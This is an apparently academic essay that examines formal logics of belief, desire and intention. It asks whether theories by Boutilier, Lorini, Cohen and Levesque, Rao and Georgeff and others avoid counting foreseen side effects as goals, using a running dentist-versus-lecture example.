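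Means-end coherence requires Ana to intend the drilling if she intends the repair and believes the drilling necessary, but ceteris paribus preference doesn't make the drilling a goal. It also doesn't make a visit to the dentist a strict goal if she doesn't care about the visit for its own sake. A theory that derives goals from ceteris paribus preference therefore describes her ends but needs something else to account for her means.

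### What holds in the best worlds

Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, considers the ceteris paribus condition too strong to apply very often, since B must be better than not-B in every fixed circumstance. His alternative looks only at the best worlds. He writes I(B | A), read "ideally B, given A":

I(B | A) if and only if B is true in all the most preferred worlds where A is true

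With no condition A, this gives whatever is true in the best worlds overall. Conditions allow preferences to have exceptions. A person can prefer coffee, but prefer tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, and prefer coffee again if it is also late at night. For any one condition, however, "ideally" behaves like a normal modal operator, so it has the same drawbacks as other such operators when used to represent wanting.

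Ana's best world is the 16-world, so ideally she gets the repair and the lecture and no pain, as with ceteris paribus preference. Now add her beliefs about the pain and the clash of appointments as the condition:

A = (r ↔ p) ∧ ¬(r ∧ l)

The 7-world is the best of the three worlds where A is true, so given A, it is ideal that she gets the repair, suffers the pain and misses the lecture. This is the side-effect problem of wrongly counting a goal's foreseen consequences as goals.

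Boutilier lets a user state only some preferences and fills in the rest of the ranking with System Z, a method the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning with defaults. System Z makes every world as good as the stated preferences allow. The result can be coarse. If Ana said only that she would ideally have the repair, the lecture and no pain, System Z would put the 16-world first and tie all seven others behind it. Since she can't have the 16-world, her stated preferences wouldn't help her choose. Boutilier recognises the difficulty and mentions systems that count violated preferences instead. If Ana simply counted violations, she would go to the lecture, which violates only her preference for the repair, while the dentist violates two preferences. But the dentist has the higher utility for her, because the repair matters more to her than the other two together, and a simple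 count doesn't measure how much each preference matters.

### What is normal and what the agent controls

An agent has to act on what it expects as well as what it knows. Boutilier therefore adds a second ranking, which orders worlds by how normal they are. "If A, then normally B" holds if and only if B is true in the most normal worlds where A is true. Suppose an agent knows that it is cloudy, and clouds normally bring rain. In the best cloudy world, it stays dry and the agent has left its umbrella at home. But the agent should expect rain, and in the best world with clouds and rain, the agent has its umbrella. Boutilier defines the agent's *ideal goals* as whatever is ideal given both what it knows and what normally follows from that knowledge.

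The normality order does not represent how likely the exceptions are. If Ana's treatment worked four times in five, success would still be the normal result, and under this method she should go to the dentist even though the lecture has the higher expected utility. Boutilier gives an example with higher stakes, in which someone runs across a freeway to save five minutes because he will normally reach the other side.

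For Ana, the 7-, 6- and 0-worlds are the most normal ones, so her ideal goals include the pain. Boutilier is dissatisfied with ideal goals for a different reason. "Ideally A, given A" is a theorem of his logic, so a robot that knows the thermostat is low will conclude that the thermostat should be low, even if its owner wants it high. To correct this, he separates the basic propositions that the agent can control from those it can't. The agent keeps only the beliefs whose truth it can't affect, and finds the best worlds where they are true. Its goals are the propositions it can control that are true in all those worlds.

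This does remove pain from Ana's goals. She controls r by going to the dentist and l by going to the lecture, but pain (p) happens to her. If she doesn't control p, then neither p nor its negation can be one of her goals.

Unfortunately, it removes too much. Boutilier assumes for simplicity that each action changes the truth of only one basic proposition. Getting the repair would then change r and leave p false, as it is now. Ana's belief that repair and pain go together is removed because she counts as able to make it false by changing r. Her belief that the repair and the lecture exclude each other is removed for a similar reason. The best remaining world is again the 16-world, so her goals are the repair and the lecture, which she can't have together.

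Boutilier anticipates that the simplification will sometimes produce goals like these. When it does, a planner reports that it can't achieve them, and the agent derives new goals that take the report into account. If the planner reports that Ana can't have both the repair and the lecture, the best remaining world is the 10-world, the painless repair, so her goals are now to get the repair and to miss the lecture. She does aim to get the repair, but she doesn't aim to miss the lecture. If the organisers moved it to the evening, she would go to both and feel that her afternoon had gone better than planned. The restriction to what she controls still keeps the pain out of her goals, but it lets in missing the lecture, which is also a side effect.

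The pain is not among Ana's goals only because the model describes dentistry inaccurately. Suppose, more realistically, that going to the dentist brings about both the repair and the pain. Ana can then make p true by going or keep it false by staying away, so she controls it as much as she controls r. The best result she can bring about is the 7-world, and the pain is again one of her goals. Boutilier suggests adding causal structure to his account of action, which would improve the account in many ways but would also have this effect.

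Another refinement, proposed by Cholvy and Garion (2003) in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, doesn't help Ana. They object that on Boutilier's account anyone who can sand a door can also unsand it. They divide up *literals* (basic propositions and their negations) so that an agent may be able to make a proposition true without being able to make it false. But they require that the agent can make the literal true without making any other literal true. Ana can't have the repair without the pain, so the repair counts as beyond her control. She has to take her damaged tooth as given, and the lecture is the only one of the three propositions left as a goal.

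### Separate orders for belief and desire

Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, also uses two rankings, one for how plausible worlds are and one for how desirable they are. The two are independent, so that an ideally rational agent never believes something because she would like it to be true. The rankings cover the worlds the agent *envisages*, which are those compatible with what she knows. She believes whatever is true in the most plausible of them. Lorini defines several motivational attitudes within this framework, including these:

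- Desire: the agent desires φ if and only if φ is false in all the least desirable worlds she envisages.
- Strong desire: she strongly desires φ if and only if every φ-world she envisages is strictly more desirable than every world she envisages where φ is false.
- Realistic preference, optimistic version: φ is at least as good as ψ if and only if, for every ψ-world among the most plausible worlds, some φ-world among them is at least as desirable.
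- Realistic preference, pessimistic version: φ is at least as good as ψ if and only if, for every φ-world among the most plausible worlds, some ψ-world among them is no more desirable.

An agent has a realistic preference for φ by itself if the negation of φ is not at least as good as φ. In effect, an optimist compares the best plausible case of φ with the best plausible case of its negation, and a pessimist compares the worst plausible cases.

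Suppose Ana envisages all eight worlds and finds the 7-, 6- and 0-worlds most plausible. Her least desirable world is pain without repair, at −3. She therefore desires the repair, the lecture and the absence of pain, since all three are false there. The idea behind the definition is that a least desirable world has no attraction for her, so desiring φ means being at least a little attracted to every situation where φ is true. So if she desires φ, she also desires "φ and ψ" for any ψ. For example, she desires the repair together with the pain. She also desires that nothing change, because an afternoon at home is better than the worst that could happen. She even desires a contradiction, which is true in no world and so in no least desirable one. This notion of desire is very weak, and Lorini offers strong desire to block the step from φ to "φ and ψ".

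Strong desire is a strict form of the first lifting, the one that compares every world with every other. Ana strongly desires the repair but not the lecture or the absence of pain. The limitation that Doyle and colleagues proved for that lifting also applies here. Lorini's running example is a pair of robots or autonomous vehicles at a crossroads, each of which strongly desires to avoid a collision and strongly desires not to lose time. Each can have both strong desires only because a collision would make it lose time, so that not losing time entails not colliding. If the two were independent, one strong desire would rule out the other.

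Whether Ana strongly desires the pain also depends on whether she knows that repair brings pain or merely believes it. If she knows this, and also knows that the appointment clashes with the lecture, she envisages only three worlds. The 7-world is then the only one with pain, and it is better than both the others, so she strongly desires the pain. It is odd that becoming certain of a side effect should make her strongly desire it.

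Realistic preference uses only those three worlds. On the optimistic version, she has a realistic preference for the repair and for the pain (7 against 6 in each case), and for missing the lecture. These are also her ideal goals in Boutilier's sense. On the pessimistic version, she still prefers the repair and the pain, but she prefers hearing the lecture to missing it, because the worst plausible afternoon with the lecture is worth 6 and the worst without it is worth 0.

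Pessimistic preference also has the odd consequence that a pessimistic Ana prefers anything she believes impossible to its absence. For example, none of the plausible worlds contains a painless repair, so none contains a bad one, and by definition she prefers a painless repair to its absence. A pessimist's realistic preferences can't serve as her intentions, because they violate consistency with belief.

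Lorini's logic is dynamic, meaning it also describes how attitudes change. A *radical* revision by φ makes every φ-world more desirable than every world where φ is false. A *conservative* revision only moves the least desirable worlds where φ is false to the bottom of the ranking. For example, if one vehicle at the crossroads learns that the other is an ambulance, a radical revision gives the first vehicle a strong desire that the ambulance lose no time.

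Ana's decision to see the dentist does not seem to be a revision of this kind. A radical revision by r would leave her ranking unchanged, because she already ranks every world with the repair above every world without it. A conservative revision by r would also leave it unchanged, because pain without repair is already at the bottom. A radical revision by "no lecture" would change the ranking, but with the absurd result that she would prefer pain without repair to the 16-world. Lorini presents these operations as changes in what an agent desires, which seems right, but Ana may decide to see the dentist without any change in what she desires.

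### Sequences of acceptable outcomes

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, don't compare sets of worlds. They start from a sequence of acceptable outcomes, from the agent's first choice to the last thing she would settle for. In their example, Alice would most like to visit John on Saturday, failing that to visit her parents, and failing that to watch a film at home. They read three attitudes off such a sequence:

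- Her desires are all the outcomes in it, unless a stronger rule favours the opposite.
- Her goal is the first outcome in it that no stronger rule excludes.
- Her intention is the first outcome in it that doesn't conflict with her beliefs.

If Alice believes that John is away, visiting him is still her goal, but she intends to visit her parents. The paper also defines a *social intention*, which must not violate any norm. If John is at home but the law forbids visits, Alice can intend to visit him without having the social intention to do so. The paper proves that a program can compute all these attitudes in time proportional to the size of the theory.

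For Ana, a suitable sequence would be a painless repair, then a repair of any kind, then the lecture. She desires all three, her goal is the painless repair, and she intends the repair. This fits philosophers' requirements better than any of the liftings does. She can want something she believes impossible without intending it, and a small rise in the value of the lecture changes nothing unless someone rewrites the sequence.

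But this success depends on what we put into the sequence. We could instead have listed complete worlds from her table, starting with the 16-world. Her beliefs would exclude the first three, and she would intend the fourth, the repair with the pain. The pain is absent from the first version because we had already decided that she wasn't after it. The ranking also doesn't determine where the sequence should stop. Ana finds staying at home better than pain without repair, but we can't infer from this whether she would settle for staying at home.

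The logic can still imply that Ana intends the pain. It includes a step that converts beliefs into motivational attitudes. For example, if Alice desires to visit John and believes that she brings chocolates when she visits him, she desires to bring chocolates. By the same step, if Ana intends the repair and believes that repair brings pain, she intends the pain, unless a competing rule, such as one for avoiding pain, blocks the conclusion. Nothing would block the conclusion that she intends a side effect she is indifferent to, such as the wear on the dentist's drill.

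Governatori and colleagues claim that their treatment of conflicts prevents the "dentist problem". Yet they argue that anyone who wants to go to the dentist either knows that the pain is a necessary way to get better or is a masochist, and that in either case "I intend to suffer some pain for getting some ends". This abandons the distinction between what an agent intends and what it only foresees. The conclusion is unwarranted because the pain is not a means to the repair.

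### What the ranking leaves open

The table shows which of Ana's three propositions, or their negations, pass under each rule based on comparing worlds. "Three" means the worlds she believes may come about.

| Rule | Worlds compared | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every world against every world; strong desire | All eight | Repair |
| The same | Three | Repair, pain |
| Other things equal | All eight | Repair, lecture, no pain |
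| True in the best worlds | All eight | Repair, lecture, no pain |
| The same; optimistic realistic preference | Three | Repair, pain, no lecture |
| Lorini's desire | All eight | Repair, lecture, no pain |
| Pessimistic realistic preference | Three | Repair, pain, lecture |

The pain counts as a goal whenever the rule compares only the three worlds, because among them the repair and the pain are both true only in the 7-world. A lifting ranks sets of worlds, and here the two propositions correspond to the same set, so no lifting can count one as a goal and not the other. To separate them, a theorist has to consider worlds that Ana believes won't come about, such as the one with the painless repair. But a rule that treats all eight worlds equally ignores her beliefs, and then the lecture or the 16-world tends to become a problem again.

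We could combine the two tests and count a proposition as one of Ana's goals only if it is true both in the best of all worlds and in the best of the worlds she believes possible. This correctly leaves only the repair, but only because both side effects of going to the dentist are unwelcome. If the dentist also gave every patient a free toothbrush, and Ana would be mildly pleased to have one, getting the toothbrush would pass both tests, even though she isn't going there for it.

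Ana's preferences are the same in every row of the table, so they can't explain why the results vary. Some of the variation comes from "other things being equal", which Doyle and Wellman define by a relation that specifies which worlds count as equivalent in a comparison. Ana's utilities don't determine which relation to use. If no two different worlds are equivalent, there is nothing to compare, so every proposition passes trivially and none passes strictly. If all worlds are equivalent, we are back to comparing every world with every other, and only the repair passes out of Ana's three propositions. If worlds are equivalent when they agree on the other two propositions, then the repair, the lecture and the absence of pain all pass.

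A defender of the bottom-up approach might reply that the choice of a lifting could express a further preference. Perhaps Ana compares worst cases because she prefers to be cautious. But a preference for caution is a ranking of ways of choosing, and we would still need a rule to get from that ranking to the claim that caution is her policy. If the rule is another lifting, we would have to explain why she uses that one too.

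Wellman and Doyle could give a more practical reply, since they regard goals as an approximation that makes planning easier. An agent's designer can choose whichever lifting leads to the best results with an acceptable amount of computation. That is a good reason for the designer's choice, but it doesn't help us say which goals a person like Ana has. She may be aiming at the repair even if a different set of goals would serve her better.

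Even with a lifting, a ranking may not settle what Ana pursues. Suppose the lecture is worth 7, tying with the dentist, and apply Boutilier's rule to the three worlds. The two best worlds are now the one with the repair and the one with the lecture. The strongest claim true in both is that she gets exactly one of the two, so that is her goal. If it is her only goal, she has no reason to set off for the dentist rather than the lecture hall, but she has to be at one or the other by three.

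## Goals as chosen worlds in logics of belief, desire and intention

A theory can avoid Ana's tie by starting after she has made up her mind. In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) assume that an agent has already chosen some of the worlds she believes possible, and define her goals and intentions from that choice. They wanted their logic to reproduce the roles that Bratman gives to intention. The paper became the standard reference for what computer scientists call BDI (belief, desire and intention) logics.

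### From choice to intention

In this logic a world is a complete course of events, so a proposition can be false in it at noon and true at four. An agent has a *realistic preference* for φ, written Pref φ, if φ is true in all the worlds she has chosen. Cohen and Levesque's *realism* condition requires her to choose only worlds she believes possible. If Ana believes that only three worlds are possible, one in which she goes to the dentist, one in which she goes to the lecture and one in which she stays at home, she must choose from those three.

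The other definitions build on this one. Fφ means that φ is true now or later, Gφ that φ is true from now on, and φ U ψ that φ stays true until ψ is true. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, the chain is:

- Achievement goal: AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ. In all her chosen worlds φ is eventually true, and she believes that it is false now.
- Persistent goal: PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ)). She has the achievement goal, and will keep it until she believes either that φ is true or that it never will be.
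- Intention: Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F∃α Happ(α, φ). She has the persistent goal, and believes that at some point she will do an action α after which φ is true.

Meyer and colleagues describe a realistic preference as a desire already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what she can get. Despite its name, it isn't a comparison, and nothing in the logic ties it to a ranking. Under realism, an agent also realistically prefers everything she believes, because whatever is true in all the worlds she believes possible is true in the ones she has chosen. Ana believes that her tooth is damaged, so she realistically prefers it to be damaged now, although she also prefers it to be sound later. The damage isn't one of her achievement goals, because those include only things she believes are false now.

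Suppose Ana chooses only the 7-world, in which she goes to the dentist.

| Proposition | True later in the 7-world | She believes it false now | Achievement goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has had the repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She has had the repair without pain | No | Yes | No |
| She has heard the lecture | No | Yes | No |
| She has not heard the lecture | Yes | No | No |
| She has suffered the pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
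| The sun has set | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Realism rules out the painless repair, and would also rule out both having the repair and hearing the lecture. Missing the lecture, which Boutilier's method counted as a goal, isn't one here, because it is already true that she hasn't heard it. But the pain and the sunset meet the same conditions as the repair.

The last clause in the definition of intention doesn't separate them either. It requires only that φ be true *after* something Ana does, not that her action make φ true. She expects to lock her front door late in the evening, after which the sun will have set. If she is sure of this all day, by these definitions she intends the sun to set.

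*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger 2007) reproduces Cohen and Levesque's original definition, which is more demanding. To intend φ, the agent must be committed to having done something after which φ is true. Just before doing it, she must have believed that she was about to do something that would be followed by φ, and her choice must not have excluded φ's following the action she actually took. These conditions rule out accidental success, but they don't stop the pain from counting as intended, because Ana knows as she sits down in the dentist's chair that she will have suffered it by the time she gets up. Both versions lack the "because of that" in Broome's account of means and ends.

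### Can persistence keep out the pain?

Cohen and Levesque claim that an agent need not intend every foreseen side effect of what she intends. This claim depends on the persistence clause, because the pain meets every other condition.

It does work in some cases. Suppose the dentist rings at noon and offers Ana an anaesthetic. She now believes that both a painless and a painful repair are possible, since she could still turn the anaesthetic down. She chooses the painless repair, so she no longer has the achievement goal of pain, although she hasn't suffered it and doesn't believe that she never will. A persistent goal would have lasted longer, so the pain was never one, and she never intended it. She has kept the goal of the repair throughout.

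A small change to the story reverses the result. Suppose the dentist says instead that every patient now gets the anaesthetic and nobody feels anything. Ana then believes that she will never suffer the pain, and this belief is one of the two conditions for dropping a persistent goal. She has therefore kept the achievement goal of pain for as long as the definition requires, so we have to say that she intended the pain all morning.

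If the dentist doesn't ring at all, Ana never stops believing that repair hurts. As long as she chooses the repair, pain is in every world she chooses, and she keeps it as an achievement goal until she has suffered it, so she intends it. Rao and Georgeff (1991) make this objection in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, pointing out that Cohen and Levesque's agent escapes intending a side effect only if, at some future time, she stops believing that it will occur. Creel and colleagues, who defend a revised version of the theory, also concede that some of the side-effect problem remains in both versions.

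I think the problem extends beyond the hard case. Two people could be in exactly the same state of mind at breakfast, yet one would intend the pain and the other wouldn't, because only one of them was going to get a telephone call.

A defender could test what the agent *would* do instead of what she *will* do. Ana would drop the pain if she learned of an optional anaesthetic, so she doesn't intend it, whether or not anyone rings. This test handles the pain better but gives the wrong result for means. If the dentist offered to treat her at home, Ana would drop her plan to travel to the surgery, though she could still go there. So by the revised test, at breakfast she doesn't yet intend to travel to the surgery, even if she has already looked up the trams. People give up a means when they find a better one, just as they give up an unwelcome side effect when they find a way to avoid it.

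Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker kind of persistence, relative to a background condition, which lets the agent drop a goal once she believes that the condition has failed. This would restore the journey as a persistent goal, relative to the condition that the repair requires it, but it would also restore the pain, relative to the condition that the repair comes with pain. We could exclude the pain by requiring the background condition to be the agent's reason for pursuing the goal, since Ana pursues the journey for the sake of the repair and doesn't pursue the pain at all. But this requirement relies on a distinction between pursuing something and putting up with it, which persistence was supposed to explain.

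### Trees of options

Rao and Georgeff, then at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, follow Bratman in treating intention as a basic attitude. Their logic has separate accessibility relations for beliefs, goals and intentions, and does not define any of these attitudes in terms of the others. They use further axioms, which vary with the kind of agent, to specify how long an agent keeps her intentions.

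Rao and Georgeff also change the structure of a world, making it a tree with a single past and a branching future, where the branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. An agent who is unsure about the facts has several belief-accessible trees. In *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), they translate decision trees into models of this kind.

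Ana is sure of everything that matters here, so one tree is enough to represent her beliefs. It has three branches, for the dentist, the lecture and home. She believes that the repair and the lecture are each optional, but that no branch has both. The only branch with the repair also has pain.

A tree is a *sub-world* of another if we can get it by cutting off branches (or none) and leaving the rest as it was. Rao and Georgeff impose two compatibility conditions:

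- For every belief-accessible world, some goal-accessible world is a sub-world of it.
- For every goal-accessible world, some intention-accessible world is a sub-world of it.

They call the link between beliefs and goals *strong realism*. An agent moves from beliefs to goals by keeping the branches she desires, and from goals to intentions by keeping the ones she commits herself to. Ana might first cut off the home branch, leaving the dentist and the lecture, and then cut off the lecture when she decides. She doesn't have the goal that the repair be inevitable until only the dentist branch is left.

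Given the two conditions, if an agent intends that something be optional, she also has the goal that it be optional and believes that it is. If she intends that it be inevitable, she also intends that it be optional. So Ana can't intend a painless repair, because no branch of her tree contains one, and she can't intend both the repair and the lecture, because no branch contains both. The logic therefore meets the requirements of agglomeration and consistency with belief.

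Ana can intend the repair without intending the pain because Rao and Georgeff don't require every goal-accessible world to be a sub-world of a believed one. Cohen and Levesque require every chosen world to be a believed one. Rao and Georgeff require every believed world to have a goal-accessible sub-world, but they allow other goal-accessible worlds that match nothing the agent believes possible. We can give Ana one of these, in which she has the repair without pain, and add an intention-accessible sub-world of it. The repair is then inevitable in all her intention-accessible worlds, but the pain is missing from one of them, so she intends only the repair, however long she goes on believing that the two go together. If Rao and Georgeff added the missing requirement, there would be pain in every goal-accessible world with a repair, and the pain would be one of her goals again.

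Rao and Georgeff use the same freedom to avoid realism's other consequence. On Cohen and Levesque's account, an agent who believes the earth is round must choose only worlds where it is round, but on Rao and Georgeff's she can believe this without having it as a goal. She can still use her beliefs about side effects in planning, so Ana can take the pain she expects into account when deciding whether to bring a painkiller. But goals and intentions are still normal operators in this logic, so the agent intends every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this problem and mention a weaker semantics that would partly solve it.

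Their solution permits the right answer but doesn't guarantee it, because they prove only that an agent *need not* intend the side effects she expects. Ana still intends them unless the theorist adds the painless world, and nothing in her beliefs or utilities requires him to add it. If he had instead added a world with pain and no repair, she would have intended the pain and not the repair. He avoids this result only because he already knows that she wants the repair.

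The same freedom also undermines means-end coherence. Ana believes that her tooth will not be repaired unless she goes to the dentist. If we add an intention-accessible world in which it is repaired at home, she intends the repair without intending to go. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, she intends the trip for the same reason she intends the pain, since both occur in every world she chooses. In Rao and Georgeff's, she need not intend either. A theorist can build a model in which she intends the trip but not the pain, but neither logic has a principle that requires this.

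Strong realism has another drawback. Bratman holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, though it can be rational to intend it without believing that one will. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff concede that strong realism captures only a weak form of this asymmetry, and that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures it better. This is probably because a tree shows what Ana could do, but not which branch she expects to take. Strong realism therefore allows her to intend to go to the dentist while believing that she could go but won't. The paper then combines the ideas behind both approaches.

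Rao and Georgeff's theory better captures how intentions control conduct. One of its axioms requires an agent who intends to do a basic action now to do it, whether or not it succeeds. The computer scientist Munindar Singh was troubled that Cohen and Levesque's theory has no such link between intention and action. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, so an agent must eventually drop a persistent goal. If she never comes to think the goal impossible, she can drop it only when she believes she has achieved it. If she is never wrong about that, she must eventually achieve it. Singh pointed out that this conclusion follows even if she does nothing.

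### Where do the goals come from?

Cohen and Levesque define intention from belief, realistic preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising, since the theory was meant to be faithful to Bratman, who had argued strongly that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a realistic preference is already more than a desire. Ana desires the lecture at breakfast, but she has no realistic preference for it once she has chosen the dentist world. Cohen and Levesque reduce intention to a choice that the agent then sticks to, not to something that comes before any choice, as Bratman's opponents wanted. This makes the reduction less useful to someone who hopes to derive goals from preferences, because it takes for granted the choice they need to explain.

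Cohen and Levesque define the intention to do an action in roughly the way that van Linder and colleagues criticized as circular. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having done it just after believing that one was about to. "Circular" seems too strong, because the definition refers to goals, beliefs and the occurrence of the action, but not to intention. Still, it treats having done the action as the goal that explains doing it, which is backwards. Ana goes to the dentist because of her tooth, not in order to have gone there.

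Another of Singh's objections shows that this criticism has formal consequences. Suppose Ana rings the dentist's bell, nobody comes, and she immediately rings again. After the first ring she believes that she has just rung the bell intentionally. She therefore can't have the goal of having done so, because an achievement goal must be something she believes false, and so her second ring counts as unintentional. Creel and colleagues solve the problem by including an expected outcome in the intention. Ana intends to ring and so be heard by whoever is near the door *now*, which she hasn't yet achieved. They conclude that an agent should intend an action for the sake of some result, not for its own sake. That is close to what van Linder and colleagues wanted, although Creel and colleagues reach it by repairing the theory that the Utrecht group rejected.

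Van Linder and colleagues also object that such theories do not explain where goals come from. Cohen and Levesque's logic has a set of chosen worlds but no account of how the agent chose them. If Ana had chosen to stay at home, which is worth 0 to her, every definition would still apply. Rao and Georgeff also leave goals unexplained.

Cohen and Levesque can reply that their theory does explain where some goals come from. An agent can adopt an intention relative to her other goals and intentions, as Ana adopts the intention to catch a tram because she intends to see the dentist. This doesn't explain why she has the goal of the repair. But every theory has to take something as given, as van Linder and colleagues do with wishes. A logic of how an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions should fit together can leave it to psychology to explain where they come from.

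This seems to me a good reply to the demand for an ultimate source. It is less convincing about the step from preferences to goals, because that step is part of practical reasoning and an agent can take it well or badly. Someone who prefers going to the dentist to staying at home, believes she can do either, and chooses to stay at home has made some kind of mistake. A logic that begins with her chosen worlds can't represent that mistake, because it leaves out the preference her choice goes against.

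## Defining goals from wishes

Van Linder and colleagues begin one step earlier than Cohen and Levesque. Their agent has wishes before she chooses anything, and choosing is an action she performs on those wishes. Because their logic represents both wishes and choices, they can try to explain what she chooses by what she wishes for.

### From a wish to a goal

Wφ, read "she wishes that φ", is true at a world if φ is true in every world the agent finds desirable from there. She need not believe she can reach these worlds. The language can express wishes for facts, knowledge and abilities, but not wishes about wishes, so it can't express a wish by Ana to care less about lectures.

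The next definitions concern action. ⟨α⟩φ means that Ana has the opportunity to do α and that φ will be true once she has done it. Aα means that she is able to do α. Opportunity depends on her circumstances and ability on her own powers, so a locked surgery deprives her of the first and a broken leg perhaps of the second. A proposition is *implementable*, written ◇φ, if she has both the opportunity and the ability to make it true by some finite sequence of atomic actions, the actions that the logic doesn't break down any further:

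◇φ if and only if ⟨a₁; …; aₖ⟩φ ∧ A(a₁; …; aₖ) for some atomic actions a₁, …, aₖ

Ana can implement the repair by catching a tram, walking into the surgery and sitting down in the chair.

Selecting is also an action, with its own conditions and result:

- Ana has the opportunity to select φ if and only if she wishes that φ.
- She is able to select φ if and only if φ is false and implementable.
- The result is that φ joins the list of formulas she has chosen. Cφ means that φ is on this list.

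The definition of a goal combines all of these:

Goal φ = Wφ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ Cφ

A goal is a wish that is unfulfilled, implementable and selected. The definition repeats the conditions on ability because a model may start with formulas on the list that are already true or that Ana cannot make true. It also means that a goal lapses automatically once Ana has achieved it.

If Ana's 16-world and 13-world are the desirable ones, she wishes for the repair, for the lecture and for both together, and none of these wishes has come true yet. She can implement the repair or the lecture but not both, so she can select r or l but not r ∧ l. If she selects r, the repair is her goal and the lecture remains a wish. Van Linder and colleagues prove that selecting a formula leaves all her wishes unchanged. This seems right, since Ana can decide on the dentist and still want to hear the lecture as much as before.

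Implementability requires only that φ be true after the agent acts, even if her action doesn't cause it. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention has the same gap. Ana can therefore implement the sunset by locking her front door late in the evening. If it is evening in all her desirable worlds, she also wishes for the sunset. The sunset fails to be a goal only because she doesn't select it.

Selecting a formula also causes a problem because it adds the formula to Ana's list only in the actual world. If she doesn't know whether it is raining, some other world is compatible with what she knows, and her list in that world hasn't changed. Unless r was already on that list, she now has the goal of a repair without knowing that she has it, and in this logic an agent can commit herself to an action only for a goal she knows she has. The remedy is to add the formula in every world compatible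 with her knowledge, as van Linder and colleagues do with commitments. The list also doesn't carry over in time, since each action leads to a new world with its own list. Selecting the repair at breakfast therefore doesn't guarantee that it is still her goal at noon.

### Seven closure properties

Because wishing is a normal operator, van Linder and colleagues test it against seven properties an operator might have. For most of them, they give an example of why an agent's wants should lack the property.

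| Property | What it says | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Xφ and X(φ → ψ) together imply Xψ | An agent wants its teeth restored but doesn't want the pain |
| Necessitation | If φ is a logical truth, then Xφ | Hardly anyone desires that the sun rise in the east |
| Closure under consequence | If φ logically implies ψ, then Xφ implies Xψ | The dentist again |
| Equivalence | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, so are Xφ and Xψ | None, since the property seems harmless or even desirable |
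| Unrestricted combining | Xφ and Xψ together imply X(φ ∧ ψ) | Someone likes peanut butter sandwiches and Camembert sandwiches, but not the two together |
| Unrestricted weakening | Xφ implies X(φ ∨ ψ) | An agent wants to be painted green, but doesn't want to be either green or crushed under a steamroller |
| Consistency | Xφ and X¬φ are never both true | Wishes may contradict each other, but goals should not |

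The first and third properties make up the side-effect problem, and the second is the transference problem.

Wishes have all of these properties except consistency. Distribution, necessitation and unrestricted combining (agglomeration) hold for every normal operator. Closure under consequence follows from distribution and necessitation, and it implies equivalence and, as a special case, unrestricted weakening. Consistency fails because an agent may have no desirable worlds, and then φ and ¬φ are both trivially true in all of them.

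The dentist example is less of a problem for wishes than it looks. Pain isn't a logical consequence of a repair, so closure under consequence doesn't make Ana wish for it. Distribution would make her wish for the pain only if she also wished that a repair be accompanied by pain. She doesn't, because the painless repair is among her desirable worlds at every cut-off that counts her best world as desirable. Knowing that repair brings pain therefore doesn't add the pain to her wishes. But if Ana wishes for the repair, she also wishes for its logical consequences, such as that either she gets the repair or the surgery burns down.

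According to van Linder and colleagues, goals have only the last of the seven properties, consistency. They prove that most of the others fail by noting that the list of choices doesn't have to be closed under anything. Ana can list the repair without listing "the repair or a fire", and she can list r and l separately without listing their conjunction. Necessitation fails because a goal must be unfulfilled, and a logical truth is always fulfilled. Consistency holds because one of φ and ¬φ is true at any moment, and the true one can't be a goal.

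They are mistaken that distribution fails for goals, although the mistake does little harm. They observe that φ and φ → ψ can both be on the list while ψ is not. But goals must also be false. If φ is false, then φ → ψ is true, so the two can never both be goals, and distribution holds trivially. The rule that matters for the dentist case is that an agent who has the goal φ and *knows* that φ implies ψ must also have the goal ψ. This rule does fail, as they also prove. Their counterexample uses a logical truth as ψ, which is enough for the theorem but has nothing to do with side effects. For Ana, we need a model in which she selects the repair but not the pain, and we can build one.

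Goals also lack the equivalence property, the only one of the seven that van Linder and colleagues thought might be desirable for wants in general. Ana can have the goal r without the goal ¬¬r. We could correct this, without changing the other results, by requiring the list to contain every formula logically equivalent to one on it.

### Awareness and the earlier definition

The idea of a separate list comes from the study of belief. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern wanted to describe people who don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In their model, an agent *implicitly* believes whatever is true in all the worlds compatible with her beliefs. She also has a set of formulas she is aware of, and she *explicitly* believes only the implicit beliefs in that set. A student who accepts the axioms of geometry implicitly believes every theorem, but explicitly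 believes only those she has thought of. Van Linder and colleagues treat the list of choices as a kind of awareness of one's wishes. They note that Cavedon and others obtained very similar properties for intentions by adding "impossible worlds", where the laws of logic can fail.

The 1995 version, *Formalising motivational attitudes of agents*, applied the awareness set to preferences instead. An agent's goals were the preferences that she knew to be unfulfilled and possible. The definition included no act of selection, so if Ana preferred both the repair and the lecture, and knew that both were unfulfilled and possible, she had both as goals.

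Unawareness also can't explain why Ana isn't seeking the pain, since she knows about it, dreads it and may pack a painkiller because of it. If the pain did follow from her other preferences, an agent as well informed as Ana would have to count it among them. In the later version, she can think about the pain as much as she likes without selecting it, which is probably the most important result of the change.

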